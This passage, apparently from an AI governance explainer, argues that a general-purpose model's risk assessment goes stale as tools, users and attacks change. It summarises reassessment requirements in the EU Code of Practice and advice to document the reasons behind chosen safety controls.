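A correct risk profile can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. A customer may connect the model to new tools, which changes its affordances. Thousands of new users may turn a small harm into a large one. Attackers also learn to get around safeguards. If a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests at release but only 80% six months later, four times as many get through, and a provider that still relies on the original test won't know.

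The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective or a model has developed different capabilities or propensities. Between full assessments, they must run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as a change in who can use the model. The Code's first draft would have required providers to revisit a deployed model's risk assessment at least every six months.

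The Code can go out of date too. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years is a long time when open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so providers shouldn't wait for a new version of the Code before changing their own controls.

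Revising a profile is easier if the provider has written down why it chose each control. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends documenting the options considered and the reasons for the choice. Suppose a provider recorded that it chose account screening because it expected misuse to come from outside criminals who would have no capable open-weight model to use instead. If an employee turns out to be behind the misuse, or a rival publishes an equally capable model, the provider can quickly see that it should reconsider screening.
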